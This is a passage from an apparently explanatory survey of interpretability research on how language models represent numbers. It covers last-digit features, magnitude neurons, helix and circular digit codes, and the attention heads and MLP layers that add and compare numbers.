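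Yu and Ananiadou suggest that these heads store memorised facts about single digits, such as 5 + 2 = 7, because disabling them does similar damage whatever the size of the problem. Disabling the addition head lowered accuracy by 46.5% on one-digit sums, 58.4% on two-digit sums and 52.5% on three-digit sums. The decrease was also similar for steps with a carry (57.1%) and steps without one (59.2%). If the head only handled carries, accuracy should have fallen much less on steps without one.

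The results rule out a head that only handles carrying, but they don't show that the head stores sums. Once its attention weights are fixed, a head is linear, so its output from "3" is the same whether the other number is 5 or 6, and it can't look up a separate answer for each pair. Looking up sums would require a nonlinear step, such as an MLP layer, or attention weights that change with the numbers. A head that moved both numbers to the end of the prompt would be just as necessary for one-digit and three-digit problems, with or without a carry. The label "addition head" therefore describes when the model needs the head, which could be doing any of several jobs.

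Research on GPT-J, a 2021 model, suggests that different attention heads handle different information during addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that patching 20 of the model's 448 heads gives 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. Most of the 20 write information about either the two numbers being added or their sum, while four mixed heads write both. A head that writes information about the sum may not have computed it, since an earlier MLP layer could have done so. The mixed heads, for example, take input from earlier MLP layers as well as from other heads.

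The smaller attention units described above offer a more detailed picture of what heads bring to the end of a prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, researchers examined the prompt "36+62=" and found three units that respond to the first number:

- one responds if the number is between 27 and 43
- one responds if its last digit is 4, 5 or 6
- one responds if its last digit is 6, 7 or 8

Only 6 is on both lists of digits, and the only number from 27 to 43 that ends in 6 is 36. Three more units identify 62 in the same way. These units correspond to numeric concepts (ranges and small sets of last digits), although each also responds to some unrelated inputs. It isn't clear where the concepts originate. Each unit reads the residual stream through a linear map, so the stream may already contain a direction for "between 27 and 43", perhaps supplied by an earlier MLP layer. Alternatively, the unit's attention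 weights may select the numbers.

Some heads that matter for arithmetic need no numeric concept. A small model that writes out its reasoning before answering has often already written the result and can copy it. Copying "98" does not require a head to represent the number's size or last digit. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) describes heads that do this copying in three families of small models. The researchers ranked heads by how much they attended to the correct answer in the written reasoning, then disabled the top heads on 100 different problems. In Gemma, disabling head 4 of layer 14 alone lowered accuracy by 19.4 percentage points. In Llama, the important heads were in layers 10 to 15. In Qwen, the function was spread so widely that the sharp change came only after about 14 or 15 heads were disabled.

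### Heads that switch on neurons for a particular answer

A head can also affect the answer through MLP neurons in later layers. Yu and Ananiadou examined this for the prompt "3+5=", which Llama-7B completes with "8". They compared the model's neurons with and without the addition head, and looked for the neurons whose contribution to the answer fell most. The first three were these:

| Neuron | Tokens it promotes | Activation | Activation without the head |
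|---|---|---|---|
| 3696 in layer 28 | 8, eight, VIII, huit, acht, otto | 6.21 | 0.95 |
| 7164 in layer 25 | six, eight, acht, Four, twelve, vier | 8.44 | 2.08 |
| 5769 in layer 19 | eight, VIII, 8, III, huit, acht | 3.79 | 1.28 |

The neuron in layer 28 is a good candidate for a numeric concept on the output side. It promotes the number eight as a digit, as a Roman numeral and as a word in English, French, German and Italian, so it is probably not tied to one written form. The neuron in layer 19 is almost as consistent, apart from "III". The one in layer 25 is much less specific and promotes several number words.

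For each one-digit addition and subtraction problem, Yu and Ananiadou selected the ten neurons whose importance dropped most when they disabled the addition head. Disabling the head reduced the activation of these neurons by 77.1%, but a large fall was to be expected given how they were selected. Disabling only these ten neurons, with the head intact, lowered accuracy by 68.4%, which is stronger evidence that they matter.

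This experiment supports a causal link from the head to neurons that promote the answer. It doesn't show that neuron 3696 is selective for eight, because the researchers picked the neurons separately for each problem. To show selectivity, they would need to check that the neuron also fires on "2+6=" and "10−2=", but not when the answer is 7 or the text is unrelated to numbers.

Other work from 2024 found that several heads can switch on the same neuron in different contexts. The neuron in that example promotes the token "number", as in "phone number" or "a number of people". It has little bearing on numeric concepts, since its output doesn't distinguish 3 from 300.

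## Last-digit neurons and directions in the first MLP layer

A successor head acts linearly, so it can turn "37" into "38" only if its input vector already represents the number in a suitable form. That vector comes largely from the first MLP layer. Gould and colleagues decomposed this layer's output and found ten directions that track a number's last digit, along with single neurons that fire at regular intervals as numbers increase. The head therefore relies on numeric concepts that an MLP layer produces.

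### What the first MLP layer adds to a token

In GPT-2 small, later layers hardly need a token's original embedding once the first MLP layer has written its output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that removing the embedding then slightly lowered the average prediction loss on 3,000 documents, from 3.047 to 3.044. The drop may be partly because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, so an embedding left in the residual stream keeps promoting its own token. Ameisen and Batson saw a related sign in their successor test, where even heads many layers later gave sensible scores for vectors from just after the first MLP layer.

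*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) also found that the first MLP layer is highly important when GPT-2 small continues sequences such as "1 2 3", and suggests that this layer acts as a further embedding. Later MLP layers may also help with succession. In 1,396 of 1,536 samples, the leading token after layer 8's MLP was a member of the sequence, and the leading token after layer 9's MLP was the next member. But layer 9's attention heads write between those two points, so they could have caused the change.

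Numeric information is already in the input embeddings, so the first MLP layer doesn't have to create it. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes probes that recover a number's value from its input embedding. The same probes scored zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings, so they were not just memorising labels.

Training affects how clearly a model's embeddings separate last digits. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares two models that learned addition, one trained on nine-digit sums and the other on three-digit sums. A probe read the last digit from the embeddings with 84% accuracy in the first model but only 11%, near chance, in the second. In a language model whose embeddings contain the last digit, the first MLP layer may mainly rearrange that information into a form that attention heads can use.

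### Separating position from sequence

Gould and colleagues proposed that the first MLP layer's output for an ordered token is roughly the sum of two vectors, one for the token's position and one for its sequence:

$$x_{i,s} \approx p_i + q_s$$

The vector for "February" would be $p_2 + q_{\text{months}}$, and the vector for "second" would be $p_2 + q_{\text{ordinals}}$. To test this, they learned a linear map that extracts the position part and treated the rest as the sequence part. If the split is right, adding the position part of "fifth" to the sequence part of "February" should give a vector that behaves like the one for "May".

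A flexible map could pass this test by memorising the sequences in its training data, so Gould and colleagues also tested the map on Roman numerals, which they had left out of training. To succeed, the map has to extract the same position from "V" as from "five" and "May". They took the transfer to Roman numerals as evidence that several sequences share a position code.

Such a split suits a linear head, which acts on each part separately and adds the results. Suppose a head reads "February". The position part adds 4 to the scores of "3", "third" and "March", and the sequence part adds 3 to the score of every month. "March" then gets 7, "third" gets 4 and "April" gets 3. The head produces the right answer without storing the pair February–March. It also raises the score of "third", the kind of side effect that Ameisen and Batson observed.

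In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) found less overlap between the directions for different sequences. The paper covers the digits 0 to 9, the months, and size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic" in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. For each set, Singh trained a linear probe to predict an item's rank from the residual stream. The three probe directions were nearly perpendicular at every layer, with cosine similarities below 0.2. Singh concludes that the model has a separate axis for each kind of order.

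This result does not refute the shared position code. In the middle layers, the digit probe sometimes predicted a left-out digit's rank less accurately than guessing the average rank would have, probably because the vector for "0" is far from the others. A direction that fits this badly is weak evidence about what digits and months have in common. Each probe also had only ten or twelve examples, so many other directions would have fitted too. Finally, two sequences can share a vector $p_i$ for each position even when rank does not increase along one common line.

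### Ten last-digit features

To find out what the position code contains, Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the first MLP layer's output. For each number, they identified the feature that mattered most to the successor head's score for the correct answer. Numbers with the same last digit tended to share it, so 7, 17 and 27 might depend most on one feature and 8, 18 and 28 on another. On average, 58.5% of the numbers with a given last digit had the same most important feature. Gould and colleagues call these ten directions mod-10 features, because a number's last digit is its remainder after division by 10.

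A different feature ranked first for the remaining 41.5% of numbers, so the coverage is only moderate. But the measure is strict, because it counts a number as a miss even if its last-digit feature ranks a close second.

They then trained a linear probe to read the last digit from the same layer's output. This is a useful check because the probe uses neither the sparse autoencoder nor the successor head. It yields one direction for each digit, and the mean cosine similarity between these directions and the matching features was 0.71, or an angle of about 45 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The two methods therefore found related but not identical directions.

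The probe also gave the right answer for 94 of 102 non-digit tokens (92%), compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits. A probe that had only memorised a label for each numeral would fail this test, so the result suggests that the layer represents the last digit similarly across different written forms of a number.

The first MLP layer must encode more than a number's last digit. If its output for a two-digit number were only the sum of a last-digit vector and a tens vector, a linear head that advanced the last digit and left the tens alone would turn 37 into 38, but it would also turn 39 into 30. To produce 40, the head would need something more, such as a vector specific to 39 or information about magnitude. Successor heads also have a general preference for larger numbers, which could help by favouring 40 over 30.

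### Neurons with a period of ten

Features and probe directions can spread over many neurons, so neither result shows that any single neuron corresponds to a numeric concept. To test individual neurons, Gould and colleagues ablated those in the first MLP layer one at a time and measured the effect on the successor head's output. They then examined how the 16 neurons with the largest effects fired across the numbers. The most common period was 10, meaning that a neuron fires on, for example, 6, 16 and 26. This pattern was clearer than they had expected from individual neurons.

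A neuron with a period of 10 need not correspond to one last digit. Consider an invented neuron whose activation for the number $n$ is

$$\max\left(0,\ \cos\frac{2\pi(n-6)}{10} - b\right)$$

where $b$ is a threshold. With $b = 0$, the activation is 1.00 on numbers ending in 6, 0.81 on those ending in 5 or 7, and 0.31 on those ending in 4 or 8. Among the numbers from 0 to 99, the neuron fires on 50, so its selectivity for "last digit 6" is 10/50. With $b = 0.9$, it fires only on the ten numbers that end in 6, and its selectivity is 10/10. Both versions have a period of exactly 10, but only the second is a clean neuron for the last digit 6.

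In the real layer, at least two neurons contribute to the feature for 6, so the evidence is stronger for neurons that follow the base-10 cycle than for one dedicated neuron per last digit.

### Changing a number with vector arithmetic

The most direct causal test changes the last digit and leaves the rest of the token's vector alone. Gould and colleagues could, for example, take the vector for "fifth", remove the feature for 5 and add the feature for 7:

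$$x' = x_{\text{fifth}} - a f_5 + b f_7$$

Here $f_5$ and $f_7$ are the two features, and $a$ and $b$ set how much of each to remove or add. The successor head then takes $x'$ as input instead of the original vector, and its output shows what the edit changed.

| Head's output | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| "sixth" | The edit had no effect, and the head still treats the token as the fifth item |
| "eighth" | The edit changed the position from 5 to 7 and preserved the sequence |
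| "eight" or "8" | The edit changed the position but also disturbed the sequence |

The expected answer is "eighth", because the head adds one to the new position. When the added digit was larger than the removed one, success ranged from 53% for months to 89% for the numbers 20 to 29.

The restriction to larger digits matters because the head already prefers larger numbers. Across the 45 possible pairs of an original digit and a larger new one, guessing at random among the larger digits would be right 20% of the time on average. The 89% result is far above this, so the features do more than push the head towards larger numbers. But the reported rates do not cover edits to a smaller digit, which have to overcome the head's preference.

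The rate may be lower for months partly because a last digit doesn't always identify one month. January and November (months 1 and 11) share a last digit, as do February and December (months 2 and 12). This can explain only some of the failures, since each digit from 3 to 9 matches a single month.

The arithmetic failed on days and letters, although successor heads increment these too. If "Friday" contained the same last-digit feature as "fifth", replacing that feature should have changed the day. The head presumably uses other information for these sequences, which is evidence against a single code for position in all ordered sequences. One possible reason for the difference is that people often write months as numbers, as in 08 for August, but rarely number weekdays or letters.

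Days can have a numeric code elsewhere in a network. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which day is three days after Friday. The model first adds three to Friday's number in base 10 and later converts the sum into a day. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary addition and used the probes' directions to steer answers about days, months and hours. They made these edits in layer 18, at the end of the prompt, and had to scale them up tenfold. The failure that Gould and colleagues found may therefore be specific to the first MLP layer, to successor heads or to the models they studied.

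The 89% success rate is good evidence of a causal effect, at least for the numbers 20 to 29. The neurons' selectivity is less certain, because Gould and colleagues measured their importance only through one successor head on one narrow task. These neurons could also fire on many words unrelated to numbers. A broader test would take little compute, because the first MLP layer's output depends mainly on the token itself. A researcher could run the whole vocabulary through the layer and list every token on which each of the 16 neurons fires.

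### Later evidence for last-digit codes

Ameisen and Batson did not test the last-digit features or single neurons, but other researchers have found base-10 codes in newer models, mostly in later layers.

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) used circular probes, which place the ten possible values of a digit around a circle, on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In Mistral's best layer, the probes recovered every number in the validation set. In Llama, there were some signs that they also worked on number words, which they had not been trained on. However, their accuracy was especially low in the first three layers. Most of the weak results in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) were also in the first and last layers, where numeric information is scattered over many dimensions. These findings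 suggest that the cleanest codes in these models are in later layers, but they don't rule out last-digit features in the first MLP layer, since a circular probe uses only two dimensions and could miss ten separate directions.

A readable last digit may also have no effect on the answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined how recent open models represent counts. The last digit became readable in the second half of the network, with accuracy of up to 85% in some models. The researchers then rotated the two directions that encode a period of 10, which should have shifted the answer by a chosen amount. At most 6 of 180 answers changed in any model, and none changed to the predicted value. The digit code in gemma-4-26b was a partial exception. The vector arithmetic on the first MLP layer is much stronger evidence, because the head's output usually changed to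 the expected number.

Researchers have also found last-digit neurons in later layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports a neuron for each of the ten possible last digits of a sum. Each neuron either ranks a sum with its digit above one without it at least 90% of the time, or consistently ranks it below. One neuron in layer 28 closely tracks sums that end in 7, but its automatically generated description concerns the format of years in texts about US presidents, so a search based on such descriptions would have missed its numeric role.

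## How magnitude is encoded in single neurons and in groups of directions

A neuron that tracks the last digit responds the same way to 7 and 97, so a model that compares or adds numbers also needs information about their size. The activations of some MLP neurons closely track a number's magnitude. Researchers have also found codes that represent a number with several directions together. In such a code, 37 is a combination of coordinates, most of which it shares with other numbers.

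### Neurons that follow magnitude

The broadest survey of single neurons covers 17 open models from five developers, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, gave each model the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40 and recorded each MLP neuron's activation on the numeral. They chose the neuron whose activation correlated best with n on some of the numbers, then measured its correlation on the others, which was between 0.68 and 0.98 in every model.

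Testing on held-out numbers guards against chance matches. Wu and colleagues found that such matches can be a large problem for neurons linked to other concepts, such as Paris. In one representative model, a standard measure of selectivity fell from about 6 on the data used to choose the neurons to about 2 on new data.

Even a highly correlated neuron gives only an approximate value of n. On the numbers 1 to 40, the typical error would be about 2 for a neuron with a correlation of 0.98, and 8 or 9 for one with a correlation of 0.68. Because the test used only numbers, it can't show whether these neurons also fire on ordinary words.

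Wu and colleagues did not record attention heads, so their results can't settle whether heads or neurons encode magnitude more cleanly. They tested the causal effect of single neurons by clamping them, which means holding the activation at a chosen value. Clamping neurons for concepts such as Paris degraded the model's output and did not make the concept appear in it. The causal role of the magnitude neurons remains untested.

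### Rising neurons and bell-shaped neurons

A neuron can track magnitude in at least two ways. A monotonic neuron fires more (or less) as numbers grow. A neuron with a bell-shaped response fires most at a preferred number and less on either side, as number neurons in animal brains do.

Ranking neurons by linear correlation favours monotonic ones. The table gives the scores that five invented neurons would get on the numbers 1 to 40. The last column shows how much more of each neuron's variance a parabola explains than a straight line does.

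| Invented neuron | Correlation with the number | Gain from a parabola |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in equal steps | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Fires equally on 21 to 40 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Fires equally on all two-digit numbers | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Parabola that peaks midway | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Fires only on numbers ending in 7 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The neuron that peaks midway has a correlation of zero because its rise and fall cancel out. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by linear correlation, they found no bell-shaped neurons in any model. They then ranked neurons by how well a parabola predicted held-out numbers and examined the top 30 in each model. They counted a neuron as bell-shaped if the parabola explained at least 15 percentage points more variance than a line and peaked between 5 and 36.

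By this criterion, 0 to 43% of the top 30 neurons were bell-shaped, depending on the model. The share was 13 to 43% in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models and at most 10% in the Qwen models. In Gemma, it was 23% in the 9-billion-parameter model and zero in the 27-billion-parameter one. Outside the top 30, every model had hundreds or thousands of well-tuned bell-shaped neurons.

Both criteria leave some doubt about which concept a neuron tracks. The invented neuron for 21 to 40 tracks a range with a sharp edge, yet its correlation of 0.87 is higher than that of the best neuron in some models. The neuron for two-digit numbers has no preferred number, but its best-fitting parabola peaks at about 28, so it would count as bell-shaped if it ranked high enough. A perfect last-digit neuron scores almost zero on both measures. The survey is therefore good evidence that single neurons carry information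 about size, but much weaker evidence about the exact form of that information.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the bell-shaped neurons respond to magnitude or to particular tokens. They compared each neuron's activations on numerals such as "17" and words such as "seventeen". In Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation between the two was 0.59 to 0.70. Random neurons in these models reached 0.30 to 0.51, so only the amount above that is evidence that the bell-shaped neurons respond to magnitude. This difference was large in Phi and modest in Ministral-8B, one of the Mistral models. In Qwen models the correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.64. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, which peaked near 18, had a correlation of 0.96.

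### A circle for each digit

Exact arithmetic needs more precision than these neurons provide. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva looked for that precision in codes made of several directions. They started with the errors Llama 3 8B made when adding seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the correct answer was 833, for example, the model was more likely to answer 823 than 834. A model that stored the sum as one slightly noisy magnitude should be more likely to answer 834.

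Their circular probes give each digit $t$ the coordinates

$$\text{circle}(t) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

Each circle needs two directions, so a three-digit number needs six. The probes recovered every digit for 91% of the numbers left out of training in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. The same method succeeded in about 70% of cases with base 5 digits and at most 16% with digits in other bases. Placing the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions worked in less than 1% of cases.

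To test whether Llama 3 8B uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle by reversing its two coordinates. Editing the tens digit this way should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10% of cases for the tens digit and in 15% for the hundreds and units digits, and about half of all edits came close. Editing a single direction for the number's value succeeded in less than 1% of cases, so the circles have some causal effect. But most edits didn't produce the exact answer, and Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also encode numbers in other ways or may pass some information on before the layer they edited.

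Encoding digits separately also tolerates noise better than encoding a single magnitude. A 1% error in magnitude can turn 120 into 121, but a digit is misread only if its position on its circle shifts by about half a step.

### A helix that combines size and remainders

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined a line for magnitude with several circles. They call the resulting shape a generalised helix. For a number $a$, its nine coordinates are

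$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]$$

and the vector in the residual stream is approximately

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top$$

The matrix $C$ gives each coordinate its own direction. A number's position on a circle with period 10 repeats every ten numbers, so it records the last digit. Its position on a circle with period 100 goes round once from 0 to 99, so nearby numbers are close together on that circle.

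These are some of the coordinates of 27, 37 and 38:

| Coordinates | 27 | 37 | 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 27 | 37 | 38 |
| Circle with period 10 | (−0.31, −0.95) | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) |
| Circle with period 100 | (−0.13, 0.99) | (−0.68, 0.73) | (−0.73, 0.68) |

A number's helix coordinates reflect both its last digit and its size. The numbers 27 and 37 have the same coordinates on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 because they end in the same digit. They differ only on the line and on the large circle, where they are 0.62 apart. The numbers 37 and 38 are only 0.06 apart on the large circle but 0.62 apart on the circle with period 10.

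Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by activation patching in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They ran each model on a sum with the wrong first number, inserted the helix vector for the correct number, and measured how much the score of the correct answer rose. The table shows the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J, for addition and for multiplication by 1.5.

| Inserted vector | $a + b$ | $a \times 1.5$ |
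|---|---|---|
| The model's own vector | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 4.85 |
| Nine leading principal components | 6.13 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial in $a$ with nine terms | 3.09 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix recovers most of the effect with only nine coordinates and does better than the first nine principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. For multiplication, the principal components do better than the helix, so the vectors probably contain useful structure that the helix leaves out. The helix's linear component adds little in either task, perhaps because the circle with period 100 also contains information about size.

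Some of this structure also appears in ordinary text. Štefánik and colleagues trained probes made of sine waves on sentences about times, medicine, cooking and arithmetic. In most layers and models tested, the probes identified more than 90% of numbers that were absent from training. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on such sentences also worked on bare mathematical prompts, but probes trained on those prompts did not work on sentences. Results from a single template, such as "The number is n", may therefore not hold in ordinary text.

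### A compressed scale with steps at 10 and 100

The line in the helix implies that 10 and 20 are as far apart as 110 and 120. Over a wider range of numbers, distances seem to depend more on ratios. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, took 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 and measured the distance between the vectors of every pair. Cacioli then compared an ordinary scale with a logarithmic one, on which the distance is

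$$d = \alpha + \beta\,\lvert \log n_1 - \log n_2 \rvert$$

On the logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. This scale fitted better than the ordinary scale in all 16 of the later layers that Cacioli examined in both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In Llama's best-fitting layers, it explained 83 to 88% of the variation in distances, compared with 14 to 32% for the ordinary scale.

This result is compatible with circular codes. Sixteen of the 26 numbers end in 0, so they would have the same coordinates on a circle with period 10, and the distances between them can't reveal a last-digit code. Cacioli planned to search separately for periodic structure only if the compressed scales fitted badly, which they did not. A logarithmic curve is also nearly straight over a narrow range of numbers, so it can look like a line in studies that use one.

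A compressed scale may reflect how often numbers occur. Wu and colleagues consider a simple model that places each number on a single noisy scale and is rewarded more for telling common numbers apart. The best position for $n$ is the fraction of all number mentions that are $n$ or smaller. If the frequency of $n$ is proportional to $1/n$ up to 1,000, then 10 sits at 0.39, 100 at 0.69 and 1,000 at 1.00. Each tenfold increase takes up about the same space, as on a logarithmic scale. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers in web text and found that frequency falls roughly as $n^{-0.77}$, which is close enough for the argument to apply. The argument concerns the whole scale, so individual neurons can still have bell-shaped responses.

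Probes also recover the logarithm of a number from Mistral-7B. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that linear probes explained over 99.8% of the variance on a constructed set of decimals and numbers in scientific notation, but only 51% on numbers in scientific papers. The researchers say the near-perfect probes had overfitted to very specific prompt formats. The 51% figure is probably a better guide to how well probes recover magnitude in normal text.

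The compressed scale has jumps at 10 and 100. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) tested six models on the numbers 4 to 20. In the hidden states, the distance from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average distance between other neighbours, while distances around 15 were normal. The effect at 100 was 3.9 to 12.7 times as large as at 10, and the effect at 150 was negligible. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a sharp break at 100 in GPT-J.

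These steps suggest that models represent the number of digits, which divides numbers into ranges with sharp boundaries. Tokenization can't fully explain the steps, because Llama-3 represents both "9" and "10" as single tokens and still shows a larger gap between them. Digit count matters less than magnitude overall. In the earlier set of 26 numbers, it accounted for 8 to 15% of the variation in distances, compared with 55 to 63% for the logarithm.

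Cacioli tested the causal effect of digit count in Llama-3-8B by shifting activations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. In layer 5, this changed the score gap between the two answers to "Which is larger?" by 0.621, compared with 0.009 for random directions. In layer 16, where the step at 10 was clearer, the change was only 0.018. A direction for magnitude showed a similar but weaker pattern, with about 4 times the effect of random directions in layer 5 and 1.2 times in layer 23. Both directions came from probes with far more dimensions than examples, so they are not unique. The edits changed the whole residual stream, so the results can't be attributed specifically to attention heads or MLP layers.

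### MLP layers for size and attention for remainders

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined attention and MLP layers separately in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They trained GPT-2 XL further on sums until it answered 99.7% of new ones correctly, then used vocabulary projection to see which numbers each layer promoted.

For 15 + 93, most MLP layers gave higher scores to numbers near 108. Nearly all attention layers gave higher scores to numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a number such as 2 (all even numbers) or 10 (all numbers ending in 8). These patterns are like long and short waves along the number line. Their sum peaks at 108 because the long waves raise all the numbers around it and the short waves pick out particular numbers among those.

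Zhou and colleagues removed the long or short waves from the outputs of each kind of layer and measured accuracy. They counted waves with a period of up to 10.4 as short, which includes the period-10 wave that tracks the last digit.

| Layers changed | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layers | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

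The errors matched the proposed roles. With the long waves removed from the MLP layers, the model usually got the last digit right but missed the answer by 10, 50 or 100. With the short waves removed from the attention layers, it missed by less than 6.

The bottom row shows that the division is only partial. Removing the short waves from both MLP and attention layers lowers accuracy to 27%, whereas it should stay near 78% if those in MLP layers were unimportant. MLP layers therefore contribute information about remainders that matters once the attention layers no longer supply it. Individual MLP layers also show this, as layer 33 favours even numbers and layer 45 favours a last digit.

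In later work on GPT-J, MLP layers have a larger role in computing remainders. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads mostly move the two numbers to the end of the prompt. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, including its short-period components, and later MLP layers turn the helix into an answer. The heads that write only the sum get it from earlier MLP layers. A head in GPT-2 XL could likewise pass on a remainder that an MLP layer had computed, and filtering the head's output wouldn't reveal this.

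There is also a mathematical reason to expect MLP layers to help. Adding two positions on a circle means combining two angles:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

This requires multiplication, which an MLP layer can approximate but an attention head can't perform while its attention weights are fixed. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the model uses this identity but could not isolate the step.

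Zhou and colleagues, the group behind the 2024 study, had found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the token embeddings of many models. *Convergent Evolution*, a later paper by the group, qualifies part of the evidence by showing that such waves don't guarantee that a linear probe can read a number's remainder after division by the period. For example, each number could be placed on a line at its last digit plus $B$ times its tens digit. If $B$ is 0.01, then 7, 17 and 27 are at 7.00, 7.01 and 7.02, separate from numbers with other last digits. If $B$ is 1, then 17 is at 8, the same position as the number 8. The average position for each last digit still rises in equal steps, so the wave is just as strong, but numbers with different last digits overlap.

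Real networks can also have waves without remainders that a probe can read. When a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, were trained on the same text, the LSTM had the stronger wave with period 10, but probes for the last digit did no better than chance on it. The transformer scored 85 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). Even counts of how often each number appears in the text have the same waves. These results weaken conclusions that rest on waves alone, but not those from the filtering experiment, which changed the model's answers.

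### What neurons and heads can read from a curve

If each number is a point on a curve such as the helix, no single neuron or direction has to stand for it. A neuron can still respond cleanly to some numeric concepts by combining several coordinates. Consider an invented direction that points towards last digit 7 on the circle with period 10, and another that also points towards 7 on the circles with periods 2 and 5. If the circles are equally large, the last digits get these scores:

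| Last digit | Period 10 only | Periods 2, 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 6 or 8 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 5 or 9 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 4 or 0 | −0.31 | −2.12 |
| 3 or 1 | −0.81 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With three circles, 7 stands out much more clearly, and a neuron with a threshold of 1 would fire only for 7. The ten last-digit features in the first MLP layer could therefore be another description of the same geometry.

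Picking out 37 exactly is harder. If the direction also points towards 37 on the circle with period 100, then 37 scores 4.00 and both 27 and 47 score 3.81, so a little noise would be enough to confuse them. With this encoding, neurons that respond cleanly to one last digit are more plausible than neurons that respond cleanly to one two-digit number.

A curve also suits the linear operation of an attention head, because a rotation is linear. Rotating the circle with period 10 by 36 degrees and the circle with period 100 by 3.6 degrees moves every number to its successor. This includes moving 39 to 40, which a head that advanced only the last digit would get wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied addition, not successor heads, so this is only a possible explanation of how those heads work. A single neuron couldn't perform the rotation, because its output vector is fixed and the required step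 changes direction from number to number. On the circle with period 10, the step from 3 to 4 points in the opposite direction to the step from 8 to 9.

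## How heads and MLP layers share the work of comparing numbers

To compare two numbers, a model has to bring information about both to the same position and work out which is larger. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced this process through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and about 124 million parameters. They found that attention heads carry a number to the end of the prompt, where late MLP layers use it to raise the probability of larger numbers. Research from 2026 is mixed on whether newer models divide the work in the same way.

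### The year task

Hanna and colleagues used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. They varied the noun and the start year to make 10,000 prompts. They left out years that GPT-2's tokenizer keeps whole, such as 1700, so that the last two digits of the start year always form one token.

They scored the model by adding up the probabilities of all the years after the start year $s$ and subtracting those of the other two-digit years:

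$$\text{score} = \sum_{y > s} p_y - \sum_{y \le s} p_y$$

A perfect score is 100%, and a model that always predicted an earlier year would get −100%. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%, and its most likely continuation was always a later year. The probabilities rose sharply just after the start year and dropped 15 to 20 years later, probably because few wars or pilgrimages in the training text last longer than that.

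### Tracing the circuit with path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes everything that depends on the patched component. Path patching limits the change to one route through the network. For the replacement values, Hanna and colleagues used prompts in which the start year ends in 01. To test the direct route from MLP layer 10 to the output, for example, they would proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt with 1732 and on the same prompt with 1701.
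2. In the 1732 run, replace the output of MLP layer 10 with its output for 1701, but only in the sum that the output embedding reads. Layer 11 still receives the original output.
3. Measure how far the score falls.

If MLP layer 10 normally raises the probability of years after 32, it will now raise the probability of years after 01, including the wrong answers from 02 to 32.

Hanna and colleagues tested all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers in this way. MLP layers 8 to 11, the last four, had the largest direct effects, along with head 1 of layer 9. An MLP layer at the last position can't read the start year, which is at an earlier position, so they then patched the routes into these MLP layers. This added six more heads, in layers 5 to 8. (In three of the seven heads, Ahmad and colleagues later examined the singular directions that locate the year.)

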